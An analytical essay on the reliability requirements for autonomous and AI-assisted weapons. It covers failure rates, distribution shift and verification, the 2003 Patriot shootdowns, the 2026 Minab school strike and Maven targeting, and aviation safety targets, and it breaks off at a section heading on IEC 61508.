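# Reliability requirements for AI systems that can kill, and how they are verified

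## What reliability means for a system that learns from data

An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets on its own once a person has switched it on. Directive 3000.09, the United States military's policy on such weapons, covers any weapon system that can, after activation, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

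Weapons have had some of this freedom since the 1980s, when the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System were introduced. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn list both systems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, and treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the technology and on how people choose to use it. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The drone can attack alone but lacks lethal authority, which is permission to select and attack a target without a person approving that attack.

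Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of decisions. A Department of Defense summary of its directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons lists reliability, demonstrated under realistic conditions, among the requirements.

### A notional vehicle classifier

A hypothetical drone patrols a stretch of road with a camera. Its software labels every vehicle it detects "military" or "not military", and the drone may fire on any vehicle labeled "military" without a person approving the shot. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Standing permission to attack any military vehicle on the road is broader than that, so the drone probably counts as autonomous under the directive.

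Each label counts as one decision, which can be wrong in two ways. If the software labels an enemy truck "not military", the drone misses a target. If it labels a school bus "military", the result is a wrongful engagement, an attack on a person or object the system should not have attacked. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system labels as targets.

The example is deliberately narrow. Horowitz and Kahn argue that software running on a weapon needs a limited, well-bounded function, and that many existing autonomous systems use older methods or computer vision, not the large language models behind chatbots.

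### Accuracy, safety and robustness

Accuracy is the share of correct answers over some set of tests. If one vehicle in a hundred on the road is military, a program that labels every vehicle "not military" is 99% accurate but useless for finding military ones. An average can also hide a serious fault. A classifier might be right about 99.9% of all vehicles and wrong about every water tanker of one make. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems worry about the worst case.

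In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how far single-try accuracy and consistency can differ in general-purpose models. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all sixteen answers right when asked each of a group's four questions four times averaged only 85.8%. These figures do not estimate how often the models fail in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. They also do not show that people are more consistent, since human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right.

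The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk falls below what society tolerates. A missile that always hits the point it aims at is highly reliable, but it is unsafe if that point is a hospital. If a missile never leaves its launcher, it endangers no bystander even though it fails every time. Because a weapon is supposed to do harm, its safety has to refer to harm that it should not do, which presumes a decision about who and what counts as a legitimate target.

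Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change. In one experiment that the committee describes, drones flown by a learned program beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, the human champions won easily. The program was reliable on the original course but not robust. A vehicle classifier that is right nine times in ten, whether in sun, fog or snow, is robust but too unreliable to use in a weapon.

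### Failure rates, nines and repeated exposure

A failure rate is either a probability of failure per decision or an expected number of failures per hour of operation, and the two are easy to confuse. If the drone's software labels 200 vehicles an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes an error every 50 hours on average. On a quiet road with two vehicles an hour, the same software averages 5,000 hours between errors because it labels fewer vehicles, though it is just as likely to get each one wrong.

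Aviation measures reliability in failures per flight hour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trace the industry's best-known figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, to a rule that catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. That life amounts to between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of roughly one failure in a billion hours.

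Failure here means failure of the whole system, whatever the cause. The directive's list of causes includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Small rates add up over many decisions. If the probability of failure in one decision is *p*, the probability of getting through that decision without failure is 1 − *p*. For *n* independent decisions in a row it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one failure is whatever remains:

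1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each decision, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 independent decisions is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one. The probability is well below 100% because some runs of 10,000 decisions contain two or three failures and others contain none.

Engineers often state such rates in "nines", the number of nines in the success rate. Four nines means 99.99% success, or one failure in 10,000. Each further nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

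| Success rate | Nines | Failures per decision | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 decisions | In 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 1 in 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9999999% | 9 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

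The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue of learned systems. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, an independent 3% chance of error on every answer would have produced sixteen correct answers only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The measured 85.8% is much higher because the errors clustered on particular questions. Clustering makes a given patrol less likely to contain any error, but patrols that do contain errors will tend to have more of them. Software that labels one model of farm truck as a rocket launcher will probably do so for every such truck in the column.

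### Behaviour that comes from examples

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, and engineers can check it against a written specification. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a study for the US Navy, describes two ways to write a specification: set out which output belongs to which input, or state the rules that the program must follow. Neither works well for recognising objects in pictures, because nobody knows how to define an image of a car in terms of pixel values.

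Engineers therefore train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For the drone, they would collect images of vehicles, and people would draw a box around each vehicle and label it. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the images through the network, scores the errors with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the weights to reduce the score. The score rarely reaches zero, and even when it does, the network may make errors on images that were not used in training. Statistical theory offers guarantees about new images, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

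A network trained to recognize military vehicles contains no readable definition of one. The National Academies committee considers the training examples to be the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input similar to several training examples should get a response similar to theirs.

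Networks can break that assumption badly. Researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that the two versions look identical, and AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, labelled the altered one an ostrich. In 2018 another group put stickers on stop signs, and a vision model classified them as speed-limit signs. Networks can also go wrong on images nobody has tampered with. The committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The labels named only the animal, so they did not rule out snow as a cue. If most pictures of army trucks in the drone's training set showed dirt tracks, the network could learn a similar shortcut, and engineers could not find it by reading the weights.

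Bloomfield and Rushby write that stating the assumptions about a system's environment is often the most fault-prone part of conventional engineering too. They object to learned components on the grounds that assurance of critical systems has always required a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

### When the world differs from the data

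Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The training data may leave out some of the operating conditions (the places, weather, sensors, objects and opponents) the system is approved for. Medical models trained on images from certain MRI scanners, for instance, lose accuracy on images from other scanners. Shift can also occur when engineers train a model partly on simulated scenes, which differ from real ones. They often do this because real examples of rare and dangerous situations are hard to get.

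Shift can also occur when every kind of object is familiar and only the mix changes. Suppose the drone's software wrongly labels 1 in 100,000 ordinary civilian vehicles as military, but 1 in 100 ambulances. If ambulances make up one vehicle in a thousand during testing, the overall false-alarm rate is about 2 in 100,000. If they make up a tenth of the traffic after a battle, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,000, fifty times worse, even though the software is unchanged. A failure rate therefore means little without an operational profile, a statement of how often each kind of situation occurs in real use.

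The system will encounter some entirely new situations. A detector that flags unfamiliar objects helps, but the National Academies committee explains that it cannot catch them all, because a network learns only the features its training task required. It may therefore miss a new kind of object that differs from the known ones in some other way.

For reasons like these, performance in the field is usually lower than laboratory estimates, and in war an opponent has every reason to cause the shift. Kroll and Berzins argue on similar grounds that field performance is *necessarily* lower. That is a little too strong, since a test set that engineers have deliberately filled with hard cases can give a worse figure than ordinary use.

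### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that those requirements are right for the real use. Suppose the drone is required to label at most 1 in 100,000 non-military vehicles as "military" on this road, in daylight. Engineers verify this by measuring the rate. To validate the requirement, they have to check whether "military vehicle" is the right category. Army ambulances are military vehicles, but the law of war protects them, so a drone that fires on one may still have met its written requirement.

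According to Bloomfield and Rushby, verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot. Learning weakens verification too. Kroll and Berzins ask what a system can be verified against when it has no explicit specification. Engineers can still set numerical targets for a learned component and test whether it meets them, but passing shows only how the network behaves on the tested cases. Any conclusion about its behavior on other inputs again relies on the smoothness assumption.

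### How engineers state the gap

The National Academies committee, drawing on what was known at the end of 2024, cited a best image classifier that was right 97.0% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It compared this with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which is a common baseline for safety-critical systems with an algorithmic component. The classifier's 3% error rate is 30 million times higher, and the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

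The comparison is rough because the 97% comes from a 2019 paper and measures errors per image, whereas aviation counts failures per hour. A camera that takes one picture a second produces 3,600 classifications an hour, which would widen the gap. A system that acts only after many classifications agree would narrow it, provided the errors do not all have the same cause. Neither correction changes the conclusion. More recent models are still weak at perception. In the 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual tasks, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less on visual tasks than on text.

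Part of the committee's explanation is how networks are trained. Training algorithms usually minimise the average error over the whole data set, so they can sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for a small gain on common ones. Another part is professional habit. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build one model that works everywhere.

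The committee wants developers to set accuracy targets for each scenario, with lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm, and to build components that report their uncertainty. It also accepts that learned perception will never be perfect, so the rest of the system has to allow for its errors. A self-driving car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down, move closer and look again. The drone's nearest equivalent is to hold its fire, which protects the unidentified vehicle if it is an ambulance but may let it shoot first or get away if it is an enemy.

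## Why the power to kill calls for near-perfect reliability

Near-perfect reliability means a failure rate of about one in 100,000 decisions or lower, though the exact figure depends on the use. There are five main reasons to require it of a system with the power to kill: a wrongful killing cannot be undone, the system makes a great many decisions, every copy has the same flaws, an opponent is looking for those flaws, and it may be hard to say afterwards who was responsible. There is a serious objection to each reason, and together they apply to some weapons much more than to others.

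*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a person can stop it. Damage potential grows with the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the speed of attack, the area the system can reach and the delay before anyone intervenes. When it rises, the probability of failure has to fall for the risk to stay the same.

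### Harm that cannot be undone

Most mistakes do no lasting harm because somebody corrects them in time. A driver who drifts out of a lane can steer back, and a bank can reverse a wrong payment. But after the drone in the earlier example has fired on a school bus, a correction can only prevent another attack.

An attack on a legitimate target can also have irreversible consequences. Scharre warns that an autonomous weapon on patrol during a crisis might attack enemy forces when its commander did not intend to start a war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a weapon guarding a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

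Holding fire can be just as irreversible as firing. If a drone spares a real rocket launcher, the launcher may go on to kill people. Irreversibility therefore counts against firing only when the system could wait, look again or ask a person, because holding fire keeps those options open. When a missile is seconds from impact, there is no time for any of them.

### One error across a fleet

A drone that labels 200 vehicles an hour labels 2,000 in a ten-hour patrol, so a hundred drones, each flying one patrol a day, label 200,000 a day. If nearly all the traffic is civilian and the drones attack every vehicle they label "military", a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would lead to about 20 wrongful attacks a day. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would lead to about two a day, and a rate of 1 in a million to about one every five days.

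The average error rate is only part of the problem, because systems running identical software could all make the same mistake. Scharre writes that soldiers also kill civilians and their own side by mistake, but different people in the same situation may reach very different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake.

Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target on any given day, independently of the others. On average there is one such attack a day, and ten on the same day would happen less than once in a million days. Now suppose 1,000 drones run the same program, and on any given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all encounter a situation where a hidden flaw makes each of them attack a wrong target. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but the attacks come a thousand at a time, roughly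 every three years.

Military aircraft have already had shared flaws of this kind. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on the jet's first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. Although the date line was well known, testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

Scharre compares weapons that could share one sensor and one targeting program but differ in how far an error can spread. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. If it hits a friendly radar, the operator can stop launching more. The Israeli Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, looking for radars. Each Harpy can destroy only one wrong target, but the operator may be unable to recall those already in the air. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could stay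 up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

Soldiers can share flaws too, since a whole army may rely on the same training, doctrine and maps, and one update can repair every copy of a weapon's software. Neither point weakens the argument that shared flaws call for near-perfect reliability much if a fleet does its damage before anyone notices the fault. That argument is therefore strongest for large fleets that act fast and are hard to recall, and weak for a single weapon with one shot.

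### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre reconstructs both cases from military inquiries and Army researchers' work.

On March 24 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have been a valid target. A separate system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have exposed the mistake, but it failed. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required a person to approve the attack. The operator accepted the classification and gave approval, and the Patriot's missile killed the jet's crew.

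The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown the weakness. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call such unwarranted trust in what a machine reports automation bias.

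After the first shootdown, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On April 2, one of them displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic-fire mode, and it fired at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C fighter and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not establish why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

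This record looks much worse as a share of engagements than as a share of chances to observe friendly aircraft. The Patriots made 11 engagements in the war, so the two shootdowns were 18% of the total, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But the Army had deployed 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Two errors in two million observations would be a near-perfect rate of one in a million, but with that many observations, people still died.

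The case supports the argument from many decisions better than the argument from shared flaws, because the two failures had different immediate causes and each destroyed one aircraft. Both involved crews, so they show that requiring a person's approval does not reliably correct a wrong classification, but not how a system without crews would have performed. Scharre reports that the Army later corrected the problems in the system and in its training.

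### Opponents and accountability

The operators of a nuclear power plant all want it to work safely, but a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. According to Scharre, an enemy's methods include hacking, sending false signals and exploiting predictable behaviour. All of these make a failure rate measured in tests a less reliable guide to how often the weapon will fail in use. If one arrangement of objects in a million fools the drone, it will occur by chance about once in a million vehicles, but an enemy who has found it can produce it every day.

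Soldiers can be tricked too, and many tricks only make a weapon miss. A man named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine catches less than half of the targets because all of them are camouflaged. Such camouflage makes the weapon less effective but need not endanger civilians. The more serious threat is an opponent who makes friendly or civilian objects look like targets. A low failure rate in ordinary use offers little protection against that, so it can be necessary without being sufficient.

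Accountability gets harder as the weapon makes more of the choices. An operator who launches a HARM can consider whether one particular radar stands in a city, while one who launches a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in a wide area is justified. Scharre holds the person who uses the weapon responsible in both cases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that when a neural network makes the choice, investigators may be unable to establish with confidence what the choice was based on.

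People can also remain formally responsible for decisions they no longer really control. At a September 2026 hearing of a US congressional human rights commission, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

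Preventing an attack matters more if inquiries and punishment work badly afterwards. But this is the weakest of the five grounds for a numerical requirement, because a system that fails a tenth as often still leaves the same gap in responsibility each time it fails. Good records of what the system did and clear rules on who authorised its use address that gap more directly.

### The human record as a standard

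The main objection to near-perfect reliability is that nobody demands it of soldiers. Soldiers misidentify targets, and some commit atrocities. If a machine makes half as many wrongful attacks as the people it replaces, rejecting it because it is imperfect means more people die. On this view, the fair standard is the human record in the same task.

That record is hard to state as a number. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance made rough estimates. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions. The same post puts accidental deaths in the military at about ten a year for a billion rounds fired, or one per 100 million rounds.

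Commenters objected that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, because a later decision can correct most errors. Others credited the engineers who design roads and cars so that mistakes are less likely to be fatal. The firearms figure is also incomplete as a standard for autonomous weapons, because it counts accidents but not cases where soldiers deliberately fire at someone they have misidentified.

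People fall well short of near-perfect reliability when recognising objects in images. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, human analysts were 84% accurate. Maven, the US military's AI targeting program, was about 60% accurate, and less than 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures predate the version of Maven that the military used in 2026. An analyst's accuracy on single images cannot serve as the standard for lethal authority, because an army whose analysts misread one object in six can still avoid most wrongful attacks, provided other people check the result before anyone fires.

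The comparison also has to include the number of attacks. If people carry out 100 attacks with a 5% error rate, five hit the wrong target. If automation cuts the error rate to 1% but makes it possible to carry out 1,000 attacks, ten do. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, allows that autonomous weapons might prove safer overall, as self-driving cars have, but notes that automation could also make deadly errors at scale.

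There is little public evidence on how civilian harm changes when a military adopts AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when AI was introduced there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that the software caused the increase, but supporters cannot cite Somalia as a case in which AI improved on the human record.

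### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

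The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound explained the damage. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the report and has not directly accepted responsibility (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, Gulf News). But in May the regional US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the Pentagon's own inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

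The best-documented cause is outdated target data. Between 2013 and 2016 the school building was fenced off from the military base, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military when it reached Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. The New York Times (2026) reported this, citing people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unheeded in systems that did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Officers then reportedly prepared coordinates without checking the old data against current images or intelligence, according to Just Security.

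Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts and thought the compound had probably come from a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. In October, EconoTimes summarised a Bloomberg investigation that cited people involved in the internal review. They said that the Maven Smart System, the software platform Palantir built for the program, had included the wrongly labelled site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

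These accounts are compatible. People let a record go out of date, software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people trusted the recommendation. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a person made the final decision. By late October the Pentagon had published neither its findings nor a release date. Minab is therefore not a known case of a system using lethal authority, and nobody has established publicly whether the attack would have happened without Maven.

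The strike is still relevant to such a system because the required error rate has to cover the whole chain, from the first record to the explosion. A vehicle or building classifier with a one-in-a-million error rate would not have helped if a false database entry had overridden its output.

### The debate on AI-assisted targeting

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposes which unit should strike a target and with which munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude, a language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, mainly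 scanning and summarising documents. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.

Critics are most concerned about speed. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon adopts AI faster than it can evaluate it. A January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates can make operators too deferential, the weakness Army investigators found among Patriot crews.

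Another dispute is about the people who are supposed to check targets. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the Minab site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. More than 160 members of Congress have demanded answers about the strike, according to *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), a campaign page from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby group. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* (2026) proposes what lawmakers should ask about AI in targeting and about protecting civilians.

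Others see AI as part of the remedy. Albergotti argues that software probably would not have made the analysts' error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Both sides can be right, because errors have different consequences in the two jobs. A false alarm from software that compares old and new images takes an analyst a few minutes to check, while a mistaken target recommendation can lead to a strike. Even a mediocre program could be worth using to compare images, provided people do not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a site is military.

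### Which uses the argument covers

One objection to requiring near-perfect reliability is that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose that an enemy truck the drone spares goes on to kill one person on average, and that an attack on a civilian vehicle kills three. Counting lives alone, the drone's attacks save as many people as they kill when one attack in four hits civilians. If one vehicle in a hundred is military and the drone recognises 90% of those, this standard permits a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times laxer than one in 100,000.

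Few people would accept a drone that hits civilians in one of every four attacks, even if it saved lives overall. To reject it, they must either give a wrongful killing more weight than a death they failed to prevent, or doubt that anyone can know the averages well enough to rely on them. The law of war supports the first position, since it forbids making civilians the object of an attack no matter how many lives the attack is expected to save. The second position also has support, because a flaw shared by many drones, or an opponent's actions, could make them perform much worse than their average in tests.

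The calculation is different for a warship under missile attack. If an approaching object is either a missile that would kill 40 sailors or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that it is a missile is above about 5%. Scharre makes the related point that militaries could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in places without civilians, such as undersea, if they tightly limited where and when the weapons operate.

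| Use | Who a wrong attack may kill | Cost of holding fire | Case for a near-perfect rate of wrongful engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defence against missiles over open sea | Crews of friendly aircraft, passengers on a stray airliner | Possibly the ship, within seconds | Weak while other aircraft stay away |
| Undersea weapon in a restricted area | Crews of friendly submarines | The target may escape or attack | Moderate |
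| Many loitering weapons hunting radars over a wide area | People near friendly or civilian radars | Enemy air defences keep working | Strong |
| Armed drone over mixed road traffic | Civilians, medics, friendly troops | Often small, since it can look again | Strong |
| Weapon that targets people in a town | Civilians | Varies | Strongest |

A missed missile is more dangerous to the ship than a false alarm, so a very strict limit on false alarms could get the crew killed if it made the system slower to fire. But the sky over open sea is not always empty. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. A navy that relies on a looser limit has to keep other aircraft out of range, or turn off automatic fire when it cannot.

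## Setting the required failure rate and dividing it among causes

Setting a required failure rate starts with a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) leaves that judgement to society, usually acting through regulators, and the job of meeting the resulting target to engineers.

The tolerated risk varies widely between activities. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100. Astronauts knowingly accept the risk, but people driving along a road under an armed drone have not, which is one reason to set a stricter limit on the risk to them.

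### From tolerated harm to a false-alarm rate

Imagine the drone from the earlier example over a busy district, where its software labels 10,000 objects in one sortie, or flight. Ten of them are lawful targets. The software detects 95% of targets, its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and the drone attacks everything labelled "military". On average, one sortie then produces:

- rightful attacks: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
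- wrongful engagements: 9,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10

About half of the attacks are wrongful, even though the software labels 99.9% of objects correctly. Non-targets outnumber targets by 999 to 1, so if the software mistakes one non-target in a thousand for a target, it attacks about as many non-targets as targets.

Now suppose a government decides that at most 1 attack in 100 may be wrongful. With 9.5 rightful attacks per sortie, that allows 9.5 ÷ 99, or about 0.096 wrongful ones. Dividing by the 9,990 non-targets gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 104,000, roughly a hundred times lower than the software achieves. In general, if *s* is the share of objects that are targets, *d* the share of targets detected and *q* the tolerated share of wrongful attacks, the highest permissible false-alarm rate is:

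*d* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

The answer depends heavily on how common targets are.

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Wrongful share of attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate needed for 1 wrongful attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1 in 1,040,000 |
| 10 | 51% | 1 in 104,000 |
| 100 | 9% | 1 in 10,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 940 |

The same software could meet the requirement during a tank battle and miss it by a factor of a thousand once most of the tanks have left. If no targets remain, every attack is wrongful and no false-alarm rate is low enough. Whoever approves the drone therefore has to set the rate for the road where targets are rarest, or forbid patrols on such roads. The detection rate matters much less. If the software found only half of the targets, the permissible false-alarm rate would fall to about 1 in 200,000.

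A requirement that limits only the share of attacks that are wrongful can permit far more deaths than its writers intended, so it also needs a limit on the total. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the drone commits one wrongful engagement every ten sorties. A hundred such drones, each flying once a day, would commit ten a day alongside 950 rightful attacks. The fleet would encounter about 365 million non-targets a year, so if the government tolerated only one wrongful engagement a year from the whole fleet, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 365 million.

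The requirement also has to define what counts as one decision. If the software labels each passing vehicle 30 times and the drone fires at the first "military" label, there are 30 chances for a false alarm per vehicle. If errors were independent, the false-alarm rate per label would have to be about 30 times lower than the rate allowed per vehicle. In practice, errors on the same vehicle are correlated, so the factor is smaller and has to be measured.

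### The one-in-a-billion figure in civil aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades each way an airliner's systems can fail by how bad the result would be. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a "major" failure condition, which might injure passengers, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which might kill a few people, should occur no more than about once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" one, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

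These limits go back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. It proved impractical to check this by adding up every hazard on an aircraft, so they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

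The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a worse accident record, about four accidents per million hours, but still arrives at one in 10 million for systems because it also requires improvement. The earlier derivation from the working life of an aircraft type gives the same final figure. None of these derivations is precise, but the FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft in service have been acceptably safe, a kind of confirmation that no autonomous weapon has yet had.

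The figure does not carry over directly to a weapon, partly because it is a rate per hour, while the software's false-alarm rate is per object. If the drone's sortie lasts ten hours, it labels 1,000 objects an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces a wrongful engagement every 100 hours. That is 10 million times as often as aviation permits for one catastrophic failure condition. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, the software could make only one false alarm in a trillion objects. The comparison is still uneven, because it holds all of the drone's wrongful engagements to the limit for a single failure condition, which is one-hundredth of the aircraft's total allowance.

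A deeper difference is that the FAA, with narrow exceptions, rejects any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A drone that fires based on one label would break this rule even if its false-alarm rate were one in a trillion. The probability limit applies to combinations of failures, and only to hazards that the FAA calls "statistically controllable".

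An enemy's attempts to fool the drone hardly fit that description. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to estimate how likely flight and maintenance crews are to make mistakes, so it has specialists check whether crews can realistically do what the design expects of them. Similar human mistakes contributed to the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike. The weapon's task is easier than an airliner's in one respect, because a drone can usually hold its fire when its systems give uncertain results, whereas an airliner cannot stop in mid-air.

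Issue 6 of *Design Safety Targets*, a regulation of the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), limits the probability of losing an aircraft through a technical fault to one in a million per flying hour. The same limit applies to technical failures that kill someone. For weapon release, the MAA wants the risk assessed for each event, because flying hours are a poor measure of it. The regulation sets no permissible rate for hitting the wrong target, and it makes commanders and the people accountable for flying responsible for collateral damage.

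### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

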